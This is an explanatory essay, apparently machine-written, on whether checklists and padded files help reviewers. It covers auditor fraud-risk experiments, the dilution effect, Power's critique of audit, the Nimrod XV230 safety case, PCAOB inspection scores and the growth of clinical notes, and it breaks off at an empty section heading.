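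## Do checklists and extra evidence improve a reviewer's judgement?

An unneeded note in an audit file wastes about a minute of each reader's time. It would do far more harm if it also made readers worse at judging the accounts. Checklists, by contrast, might improve reviewers' judgement by telling them what to look for. Researchers have tested both ideas on auditors, usually by describing a company and asking how likely it is that its managers have falsified the accounts.

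### Checklists for finding fraud

Auditors call warning signs of fraud "red flags". For example, managers may limit what the auditors can see, or their pay may depend on aggressive sales targets. A red-flag questionnaire is a list of such signs on which the auditor ticks those that are present.

In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Pincus compared auditors with and without a questionnaire. The questionnaire made no significant difference on a case without fraud, but when there was fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those without it.

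Auditors who used the questionnaire considered a fuller and more uniform set of possible signs of fraud, according to a review of fraud research in the American Accounting Association's *The Auditor's Report* (2001). *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (Wood, 2012) reports two guesses by Pincus about what went wrong. Users may have missed relevant facts, or they may have considered a balanced mix of good, neutral and bad signs while the unaided auditors concentrated on the bad ones.

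Asare and Wright tested two tools in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (2004). They gave 69 auditors a case that the SEC had prosecuted as fraud. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and some had none. Separately, some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, while others had to devise their own. A panel of experts had decided which procedures would be effective.

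Auditors with the checklist gave lower risk ratings than those without it, although the company was fraudulent. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective procedures than those who started from scratch, and were no more willing to call in a fraud specialist. The risk ratings had no detectable link with the quality of the procedures, but auditors who gave lower ratings were less inclined to consult a specialist. The checklist's most likely harm was therefore that it discouraged auditors from asking for help.

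*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* (Simon, 2008) suggests that an auditor can distrust a company's managers without knowing how they are cheating, which may explain why auditors who saw more risk did not plan better tests. Simon asked some auditors to connect the warning signs to what the managers wanted. For example, if a company has raised its customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for bad debts, and its managers want profits to keep rising, the company may be selling to customers who won't pay. Auditors who received this prompt found more of the risks related to the actual fraud, without listing more risks overall, and auditors who found more of those risks chose more procedures aimed at the fraud.

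A plain instruction can help too. The American Accounting Association review reports that Knapp and Knapp (2000) found auditors did better when explicitly told to assess the risk of fraud, especially if they were managers. But in Zimbelman's 1997 experiment, auditors who assessed fraud separately from honest error spent longer reading the red flags and budgeted more hours, whether the risk was high or low. They still chose the same procedures as the other auditors.

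Part of the trouble may be that many of the flags don't predict fraud. Albrecht and Romney (1986), in the same review, compared 87 flags across cases with and without fraud, and only about a third were predictive. Many of the useful ones concerned the managers personally, such as executives living beyond their means, which an auditor is unlikely to learn from the company's books. Experienced auditors also disagree about which flags matter. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) showed 41 fraud-related factors to seven audit managers, and all seven agreed on only five as signs of fraud.

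### A checklist for something else

A checklist can also affect judgements about things it doesn't cover. Many audit firms use disclosure checklists to see whether a company's accounts contain each item of information the rules require. These checklists don't show whether the accounting is reasonable.

Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, gave 55 Dutch auditors two cases of aggressive accounting that broke no rule. A company used a patent write-down to lower the year's profit in the first case and a construction contract to raise it in the second. About half the auditors filled in a disclosure checklist, with 14 items for the first case and 11 for the second, before rating how acceptable the accounting was on an 11-point scale. Their average ratings were 6.22 for the first case and 5.78 for the second, compared with 4.21 for both cases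 among auditors without a checklist.

The checklist made a larger difference when auditors were told that the company's management had hired them than when they were told that an independent audit committee had. In both cases, the auditors hired by management gave the lowest average rating of any group when they had no checklist and the highest when they had one. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), proposes that filling in the list makes auditors less critical, which leaves more room for bias towards the client.

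The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that the lenient auditors were wrong. But they had no good reason to be lenient, because the checklist gave them no information about the question. Auditors who marked more items as missing were no stricter than the rest, which suggests that something about completing the form made them lenient, regardless of how many items they ticked.

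### Checklists that worked

Van Rinsum and colleagues cite two studies in which aids helped auditors. In an experiment by Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1996), a checklist that helped auditors recall what they knew improved their estimates of probability. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006) found that auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls spotted more weaknesses than auditors without one.

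The best-known successes come from hospitals, where researchers can count infections and deaths instead of asking for ratings. Pronovost and colleagues worked with intensive care units in Michigan for *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006). A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The researchers promoted five precautions:

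- washing hands
- covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers
- cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine
- avoiding the groin where possible
- removing lines that patients no longer need

Staff used a checklist and could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Across 103 units, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

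*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Teams paused to go through it before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

Then the Canadian province of Ontario told its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The uncertainty around the estimate ran from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death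 to a rise of 3%. That range doesn't rule out a benefit, but a halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals, was well outside it.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the two lists contain different kinds of items. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Up To Code*, the surgeon Atul Gawande argues in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) that checklists improve complex professional work by making sure people take the necessary steps. The catheter list works this way. Researchers already knew that each step reduced infections, so a doctor produces the benefit by following the list. An auditor with a red-flag list still has to decide what the ticked items add up to, which is the hard part.

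The explanation fits the internal-control questionnaire, which prompted auditors to look for known kinds of weakness, but it can't explain why the surgical checklist seemed to save many lives in eight hospitals and few, if any, in Ontario.

In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), a commentary on the Ontario study, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Leape offered a different reason, that the surgical teams had probably not really used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly complete compliance, but they were reporting on themselves, and a team can tick the boxes without stopping to talk. This is plausible, though a defender of checklists could say the same after any failure. It doesn't explain the results of the fraud experiments. Wood's auditors filled in their questionnaire during the experiment, and those who had one spent an average of 26 minutes on the case, compared with 23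 for the rest. All the auditors who got a checklist from van Rinsum's team completed it.

The Michigan units received training and regular reports of their infection rates along with the checklist, and neither that study nor the eight-hospital one had a separate control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Ontario started with a lower death rate, so its hospitals had less room to improve. Burian, Clebone and Dismukes (2018), in *More Than a Tick Box*, call the evidence for medical checklists mixed and recommend designing each one around its users, from first idea to retirement, though in practice safety managers rarely retire one.

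Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, think fraud researchers have judged checklists too harshly. They point out that much of the criticism is of generic lists whose users combine the signs by judgement alone. They recommend fitting the list to the client and combining the answers with a formal model. An experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) supports them. Auditors whose software suggested a risk rating did better than those with a checklist or no aid, and auditors who worked through the case in a dialogue with an expert system did best.

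The studies give good reason to list steps that are known to matter and that someone can see being skipped, but much less reason to list considerations and hope the reader will weigh them properly. The same applies to requirement checklists for people reviewing AI agents. A reviewer can answer "Did any tool call return an error?" from the log, and that question would have led the charity's bookkeeper straight to the refunds file. If the question is "Did the agent take account of refunds?", a reviewer may tick it just because the agent wrote a sentence about refunds.

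### The dilution effect

Many of the facts in a long file have no bearing on the conclusion. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that people often fail to ignore such facts, and that their judgements become less firm when irrelevant facts accompany good evidence. They called this the dilution effect.

To see why it is a mistake, suppose 10 out of 100 companies are committing fraud. An auditor finds evidence that is six times as common among fraudulent companies as among honest ones, appearing at 60% of the former and 10% of the latter. Then 6 fraudulent companies and 9 honest ones have it, so the chance that a company with this evidence is fraudulent is 6 in 15, or 40%.

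Now the auditor learns that the company has cancelled one of its staff holidays. Suppose a third of fraudulent companies and a third of honest ones have done the same. Of the 15 companies with the evidence, 2 fraudulent and 3 honest ones have also cancelled a holiday. The chance of fraud is still 40%, and it would stay the same however many facts the auditor added that were equally common in both groups.

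A reader who averages gets a different answer. Imagine one who asks what each fact would suggest alone and takes the mean. The strong evidence suggests 40%. The holiday suggests 10%, the rate among companies in general, because it carries no information. With n irrelevant facts in the file:

averaged estimate = (40% + n × 10%) ÷ (n + 1)

| Irrelevant facts | Correct estimate | Averaged estimate |
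|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 17.5% |
| 9 | 40% | 13% |

If the auditor would investigate any company above 30%, a single mention of a cancelled holiday would be enough to prevent an investigation. Real readers are unlikely to be this crude, but averaging also has a less obvious consequence. Suppose the extra fact is weak evidence of fraud, twice as common among fraudulent companies as among honest ones. It should raise the estimate from 40% to 57%. Alone it would suggest only 18%, so a reader who averages the two figures lowers the estimate to 29%. More evidence of guilt makes this reader less suspicious, so a file could mislead them even if every page in it were relevant.

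Psychologists usually explain dilution by similarity rather than literal averaging. In this view, an auditor compares the company with a mental picture of a fraudulent one. A cancelled holiday or a recycling scheme isn't part of that picture, so the company looks less like a fraud, even though neither is evidence about its honesty. Eilifsen and colleagues add that sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones takes mental effort, and people have little to spare when a judgement already involves many facts.

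### Dilution among auditors

Hackenbrack (1992) was the first to find the effect in auditors. The auditors assessed how much a company's exposure to fraudulent reporting had changed, and their judgements were less extreme when they saw irrelevant evidence alongside relevant evidence. When the relevant evidence pointed to rising risk, irrelevant good or bad news about the company moderated their judgements more than neutral facts did. When it pointed to falling risk, the type of irrelevant evidence made no difference.

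Holding auditors accountable for their judgements may not stop irrelevant information from diluting them. Hoffman and Patton (1997) found dilution whether or not auditors were accountable to their superiors. Accountable auditors gave more cautious ratings of fraud risk, but they were no better at ignoring irrelevant information. Glover (1997) also found that accountability made no difference to dilution. However, Wood reports that Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) found that accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how large it was.

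Glover found that time pressure reduced dilution but didn't remove it, perhaps because people in a hurry skip irrelevant details. This is a weak reason to hurry reviewers, because in a later experiment by Braun (2000), auditors under time pressure were less likely to notice signs that could have led them to a fraud.

Experience looks more promising. Shelton (1999) found dilution in senior auditors, who have a few years' practice, but not in managers and partners. In many firms, seniors assess fraud risk first and managers then review their assessment. A manager who starts from a senior's diluted rating may be less protected than one who starts from the evidence, though Shelton's result doesn't settle that.

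### How large is the effect, and is it real?

Eilifsen and colleagues ran two experiments in Norway. Participants read about companies that matched a fraud profile and showed three strong red flags, and estimated the chance of fraud. They then read three extra facts and estimated it again. Some participants gave a probability for one company, while others said how many of 100 such companies they expected to be fraudulent, a format that earlier research had found easier to reason with.

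The first experiment kept 108 participants, 70 of them practising auditors with about two and a half years' experience on average. The second kept 110, of whom 82 were practising auditors with more than eight years on average. These were the mean estimates:

| Experiment and extra facts | Probability format: before → after | Frequency format: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First, favourable | 69.7% → 44.3% | 25.7% → 17.4% |
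| First, neutral | 47.7% → 42.5% | 29.2% → 20.9% |
| First, unfavourable | 62.4% → 62.4% | 42.4% → 47.5% |
| Second, favourable | 68.5% → 69.4% | 45.8% → 45.3% |
| Second, unfavourable | 63.3% → 64.5% | 59.9% → 62.1% |

Dilution probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 70% to 44%. The favourable facts in the first experiment were that the company had an internal audit department reporting to the board's audit committee, that its managers communicated ethical values well, and that they investigated departures from the company's controls. The researchers classed these facts as non-diagnostic because most or all of the seven audit managers said the facts did not point to fraud. But they may still be evidence against it. In a model that Bell and Carcello (2000) built from 77 frauds and 305 other audits, a weak control environment was one of the significant predictors of fraud, so an auditor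 who learns that controls are good has some reason to worry less.

In the second experiment the extra facts really were irrelevant. The favourable ones were a cut in local property tax, generous staff benefits and a recycling project, and the unfavourable ones were a change of advertising agency, a possible strike and an expired patent. The estimates moved by about two points at most, mostly upwards. The participants were more experienced, which may have helped. They also saw the irrelevant facts on a separate page after they had committed to an answer, and facts presented that way are easier to disregard than the same facts scattered through a file.

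The frequency format only slightly reduced the effect of favourable facts as a share of people's first estimates, from a 36% fall to a 32% fall. In percentage points, the fall shrank from 25 to 8, but people using the format had started much lower. Its clearer benefit was to lower those first estimates. Given the fraud rate and the profile's error rates alone, the correct answer was just under 8%. Nobody knows how much the three red flags should have raised that, but first estimates of around 60% or 70% were probably too high. If so, some of the participants swayed by the extra facts ended up closer to the truth.

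Other psychologists think dilution is partly an artefact of experiments. People in conversation expect each other to say only what is relevant, so a participant who reads that a company recycles its by-products may reasonably suppose the researcher mentioned it for a reason. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that this explains the auditors' results, because auditors sift irrelevant information every day. But they accept that it might explain why some participants grew more suspicious after reading unfavourable but non-diagnostic facts.

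A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. According to van Rinsum and colleagues, Waller and Zimbelman (2003) looked at records of real audits and found that auditors gave too little weight to a crucial sign of misstatement, compared with a statistical model. Dilution would produce this result, though auditors could underweight a sign for other reasons.

Padded files can still do harm even if the conversational explanation is right. One person writes a file for another, and the reader may assume that a colleague had a reason to include each page. Readers may assume the same about what an agent chooses to put in its report. But nobody chooses the entries in an automatic log for their importance, and a reader who knows this has less reason to look for meaning in each one.

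### Irrelevant facts and a checklist together

Wood tested the two problems together by asking 140 senior auditors from four large firms to rate the risk of fraud, from 0 to 9, in a case about a textbook publisher. Half the auditors had a 19-item red-flag questionnaire. Some versions of the case contained only relevant information, and others added six irrelevant facts, such as last year's audit finishing slightly under budget. Wood measured dilution as the drop in the average rating when the irrelevant facts were present.

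Auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk 0.63 points lower when the case contained irrelevant facts. Auditors without it rated the risk 0.15 points higher, so they showed no dilution. Wood suggests that a list of red flags encourages people to judge by resemblance, so they treat whatever isn't on the list as a sign of honesty.

The evidence is thin. The difference between the groups was only narrowly significant (p = 0.040, one-sided). Among auditors with the questionnaire, neither the drop in the high-risk case nor the drop in the low-risk case was significant on its own. The unaided auditors' results also contradict Hackenbrack's, so auditors don't always show dilution.

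The averages for the high-risk case are still worth a look:

| High-risk case | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| With questionnaire | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| Without questionnaire | 6.07 | 6.60 |

When the file was lean, auditors with the questionnaire saw more risk than those without it, as its designers would want, but this advantage disappeared when the file was padded. Each figure comes from only 15 to 20 people, so the pattern needs testing in another experiment before it can be treated as a result. If it held up, it would help explain why the same kind of checklist can look useful in one study and harmful in another.

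Wood proposes collecting evidence and weighing it in separate steps. A senior could fill in the questionnaire and a manager could make the judgement, or a formula could turn the answers into a first rating. A formula gives an irrelevant fact no weight, however often it appears in the file. For example, Bell and Carcello's model correctly identified 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 11% of the other audits, so its warning is about seven times as likely for a fraudulent company as for an honest one. But they needed 77 known frauds to build it, and most reviewers have no such collection of past cases with known outcomes.

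## How does a review come to check the file instead of the work?

The auditors in those experiments were trying to judge a company, but reviewers can also drift into judging only whether the file is in order. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of how this happens in *The Audit Explosion*, a 1994 pamphlet, and *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book.

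### Power's argument

Under Margaret Thatcher, British public bodies gained more freedom to manage themselves, but ministers still wanted central control. Michael Power argued that audit let ministers grant that freedom while keeping control. Methods from financial auditing spread to medicine, teaching and environmental policy, where they changed the work as well as checking it.

In an invented hospital ward, nurses are supposed to look in on every patient each hour of the night. An inspector can't watch all night, so the hospital has the nurses sign a sheet at each visit. Signing becomes part of the job, and a signed visit counts for more than noticing that a patient is frightened. After a year there are thousands of sheets, too many to read, so the inspector asks whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing them. It does, so the ward passes, and it would pass even if the nurses filled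 in the whole night's sheet at six in the morning.

In what Power calls a systems audit, auditors examine an organisation's own system for monitoring itself "rather than the real time practices". *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile but detailed reading of Power's argument, quotes this description. Power thought such audits made organisations auditable without making them more accountable.

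Organisations can protect themselves by keeping the audit and the work apart, which Power calls decoupling. A few people prepare the documents and deal with the inspectors while everyone else carries on as before. This limits the damage a bad audit can do, but it also means a good audit has little effect. Where the separation fails, people start working towards whatever the auditors look at. Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1999) that audits often harm organisations this way, by imposing their own values. A later paper by Power describes a typical professional under audit as "skilled at games of compliance but exhausted and cynical about them too".

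In Power's view, auditors and regulators have little reason to object. The public expects more assurance than an audit provides, so auditors can charge for that higher level of assurance and regulators can appear to be supervising closely. Failed audits usually lead to more auditing.

### How good is the evidence for it?

Maltby first objects that Power never defines an audit. Power treats environmental, medical and financial audits as one idea, so every new use of the word counts as evidence that the idea is spreading. Maltby also doubts that financial audit was the model for the rest, because the English Exchequer was auditing public money in the twelfth century, long before limited companies existed.

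The lack of measurement is a more serious problem. Maltby reports that Hood and colleagues (2004) studied public management in eight countries and found that audit's role had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They suggested that Power's thesis was "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that he had looked for audit where it had grown. In *The audit society*, a set of second thoughts, Power (2000) accepts that many of his claims need more empirical support and that researchers still have to show that the audit explosion was more than a British phenomenon.

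Power objected to one narrow kind of audit pushing out other ways of holding people to account, including face-to-face ones. On the day the pamphlet came out, he wrote in The Independent that rigorous audits were necessary to prevent fraud and waste. Maltby suspects that the complaint about audit is really professionals' "stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Some of it may be, but that isn't a fair summary of Power's argument.

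In the blog post *On the Frontlines*, internal auditor O'Regan (2022) finds Power's warnings convincing and still unheeded. O'Regan grants that checklists make reviews more reliable by removing individual reviewers' quirks, and that most individual audits are justifiable, but sees a problem in the total amount of auditing, which no single auditor can reduce. O'Regan offers no measurements either, and concludes that internal auditing is the branch least prone to box-ticking.

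Hood's study counts against the claim that audit has spread everywhere, but it has no bearing on the claim that auditors tend to examine records and systems because these are easier to examine than work. That second claim could be true or false even in a country with very few audits, and testing it requires looking at what particular reviewers did.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar. Their last radio call came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of a Harrier above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14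 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review that reported in October 2009. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so the physical cause is an inference. Fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, got into a compartment low in the fuselage and touched a hot-air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had each introduced part of this hazard.

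People had looked for such hazards while preparing the Nimrod's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in given conditions. The Nimrod's took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

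The file included the duct under Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire risk that BAE had listed but not properly assessed, according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable".

Some of what the file did contain about that part of the aircraft was false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which the regulator wrote for people preparing such documents today, sets out the errors:

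| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation covered the duct | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others |
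| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 couplings on operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight |

The file also omitted a valve, just ahead of the compartment, that could expel fuel during refuelling. The fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep in through the joints, as had already happened in service.

Any Nimrod crew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and an engineer with a torch could have corrected the one about insulation. But nobody had involved the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

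### How the independent check failed

QinetiQ's job was to catch errors like these. Its staff approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The person they sent to the crucial handover meeting was poorly briefed and asked no searching questions. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully either, and had put a relatively junior person in charge. BAE's representatives gave both teams the impression that the job was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

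BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE's point is fair, but it doesn't affect the findings about the file, because the file would have described a fire suppression system that didn't exist even if XV230 had landed safely.

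Haddon-Cave also listed twelve faults common to military safety cases, the first of which was excessive length. Consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". The language was obscure, and trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside firms wrote the documents with little help from the people who flew or repaired the aircraft, often only to comply with a rule. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, then left the finished case on a shelf. Auditors tended to examine how a safety case was produced rather than its substance.

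At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, said that auditors would "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. They assumed their task was to compare the railway's conduct with its accepted safety case, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. His account is very close to Power's description of the systems audit, and he had no theory about society to defend.

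One disaster can't show how common such failures are, because safety cases that work don't lead to public inquiries. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes practice across industries as mixed, with some good examples but many more in which people don't use safety cases effectively. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, and recommended keeping them in a shorter form that the military would write itself.

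### How much of the blame belongs to length?

The list of twelve faults describes military safety cases in general, but the review's specific findings about the Nimrod point mostly to causes other than too much paperwork.

Haste best explains why hazards were left open. The review found that BAE planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners, and assessing H73 properly would have made the file longer. Outsourcing, or at least the failure to involve operators that came with it, explains why nobody corrected the statement about when the duct was in use. The assumption that the Nimrod was safe had a wider effect. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, so those involved believed it was "safe anyway" and saw the safety case as paperwork. People who think they already know the answer have little reason to slow down, consult an engineer or read a report before approving it. Budget cuts and reorganisation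 at the ministry made all of this worse.

Length can't be the main reason that QinetiQ's staff missed the errors, because they didn't read the reports at all, though they might have been more willing to open a ten-page report.

The file's length probably helped to hide the unfinished work. BAE's representatives could leave the open hazards unmentioned only because nobody else at the meeting knew how many there were. Approval would have been much harder to give if the first page had shown that 40% of the hazards were still open. And when a file presents every hazard the same way, even a conscientious reader may lose concentration before reaching the one that matters. These are reasonable inferences about the Nimrod, but the review's summary doesn't report that any reader gave up because the file was too long.

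The London Review of Books article describes a comparable case, in which a butcher's products caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher had a written plan for controlling hazards, presumably far shorter than a military safety case. The plan listed quality awards that didn't exist, claimed that meat was cooled at a physically impossible speed, and ignored the handling of bought-in products, where the fatal errors occurred. Environmental health officers inspected the business and spotted none of this, though they could have tested the cooling claim with a thermometer.

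### When inspection scores improve

Scores make reviews easier to compare, but they can hide whether the reviewer looked at the work. On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, published its latest inspection reports on the largest firms. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding, which means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), that share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

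George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, disputed the meaning of these figures on CLS Blue Sky Blog that September. The firms had been improving, but extending the earlier trend would have put the 2025 rate at 14% to 17%. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm, and Kramer rules out luck, putting the odds of a chance fall at 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together and 1 in 6,000 for Ernst & Young. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the calculations and Kramer checked them. Singling out Ernst & Young because it had the steepest fall makes a coincidence up to four times as likely, but still very unlikely. The calculations don't account for any change in which audits the inspectors chose, and Kramer would like Congress to ask about that.

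The published rate depends on more than the quality of audits:

published rate = share of inspected audits with a gap visible in the file × share of those gaps that reach the final report

Suppose that 25% of audits had a visible gap in 2024 and 80% of those gaps reached the final report, which gives the published rate of 20%. The rate would fall to 8% if the share of audits with a visible gap fell to 10%, or if that share stayed at 25% but only 32% of the gaps reached the report. These shares are invented, since the PCAOB doesn't publish either one.

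Inspectors may find fewer gaps in audit files because auditors are doing work they used to skip, or because they are writing down work they were already doing. The second change would improve the files without making the audits more thorough, and inspectors who rely largely on files would have difficulty telling which had happened.

Kramer suspects that fewer findings are reaching the final reports. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to challenge it with the Board, and the SEC had replaced almost all of the Board's members under the second Trump administration. In July, a law firm told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings. A year earlier, all four reports had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July, as one would expect if the Board had spent longer on some firms' objections.

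That evidence is thin, and Kramer admits to "piling one speculation on top of another". Even if firms persuaded the Board to drop findings, the inspectors may have been wrong to propose them. The law keeps drafts and challenges confidential, so the PCAOB may be unable to defend itself. But Kramer thinks it is even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to a huge, simultaneous improvement at four firms.

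The audit committee of a company that uses one of these firms may ask to see which findings in the draft report are missing from the final one. That would show whether the Board had been lenient, or at least where to look. Finding out whether a firm's work has improved, or only its files, requires evidence from outside the files, such as how many companies later have to correct accounts that the firm approved. Those corrections can take years to emerge.

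### Signs of a review of form

The clearest sign that a review is checking the file instead of the work is that the reviewer's decision couldn't have depended on the file's contents. QinetiQ's staff approved reports they hadn't read, so they would have approved them whatever the reports contained. Similarly, if 40% of the hazards could be left open without delaying approval, then closing them was never a condition of approval.

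Another reason is that nobody compares the file with the thing it describes. One visit to a Nimrod would have shown that the fire suppression system was missing, and a thermometer would have shown that the butcher's recorded cooling times were wrong. Reviewers need to check an agent's trace in the same way, for example by opening the charity's refunds file.

Another bad sign is that the people who do the work don't know the file exists, as at RAF Kinloss. The file is then completely decoupled from the work, because a document that no crew or engineer has seen can't affect how they fly or repair the aircraft.

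A reviewer who asks only whether a checking procedure exists is doing what Power calls a systems audit. This can be sensible, since nobody could watch every nurse every night. But the reviewer should still check a few of the signed records against the patients.

Reviews of form also rarely produce unwelcome news. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases tended to give the answer the customer wanted. But companies can pay for a review and still get one of substance. Maltby cites a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that found lethal dangers to workers at a factory making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

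An improvement in scores is a warning sign when nobody can trace it to a change in the work. When the Big Four's results improved in the 2024 inspections, the PCAOB published a staff study of the reasons alongside the results. When Kramer wrote, it had published nothing similar about the much larger improvement in 2025.

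## What happens when there is more to read than reviewers have time for?

QinetiQ's staff approved the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports, though they could probably have found the time. For some reviewers, reading the file would take longer than they have for the whole job. Medicine has the best measurements of this problem, because hospital software stores every note with its author and time of writing.

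### How clinical notes grew

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, measured 2.7 million notes from office visits at a teaching hospital in Oregon. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The researchers could also compare about a million of the notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of text that matched word for word rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

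Most of the added text was therefore repeated. On those figures, a typical note had about 209 new words in 2009 and 265 in 2018, so only about 55 of the 241 extra words were new. These estimates are rough because the medians for length and repetition come from different sets of notes. Repeated text can still be useful. For example, a doctor who opens only the latest note needs to see the patient's list of medicines there, even if it hasn't changed.

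Clinicians typed 29% of the text in 2018 notes, copied 15%, and got the other 56% from templates. Templates, like an agent's log, add text without anyone deciding that a reader needs it in that particular case. Commentators usually blame long notes on copying and on American billing rules, which the authorities have since relaxed. Rule and colleagues also found that trainees wrote notes 26% longer than other clinicians did, and that people who had joined the hospital recently wrote more than those who had joined earlier. The researchers couldn't explain why the newer arrivals wrote more.

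Long notes also accumulate. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the words already on file when patients arrived at emergency departments in a Wisconsin health system. In 2006 the median patient had 5 notes containing 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had a file longer than *Moby Dick*. Reading 58,662 words would take about four hours at 240 words a minute. Emergency doctors often see three or more new patients an hour, so they have about 20 minutes per patient for everything, including the examination, tests and treatment.

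Part of the increase came from the hospital starting with an empty system when it introduced electronic records in 2006. Growth in the median word count also slowed, from 89% between 2014 and 2018 to 21% over the next four years. The number of notes grew faster than the number of words, so shorter notes alone would not have solved the problem.

When doctors have too many notes to read, they skim them and filter the list, but a filter can hide an important note. Patterson and colleagues don't conclude that hospitals should store less. They cite research in which access to old records improved emergency doctors' diagnoses.

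Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, found that 250 daily notes at two Seattle hospitals were viewed an average of 16 times each. Staff read notes signed before noon more than later ones, and authors signed 29% of notes after 4 p.m. Readers disagreed about what was padding. Nurses and therapists liked detailed notes but wanted the laboratory and radiology sections removed, while the heads of hospital services thought the medication list should stay.

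### Do longer notes harm patients?

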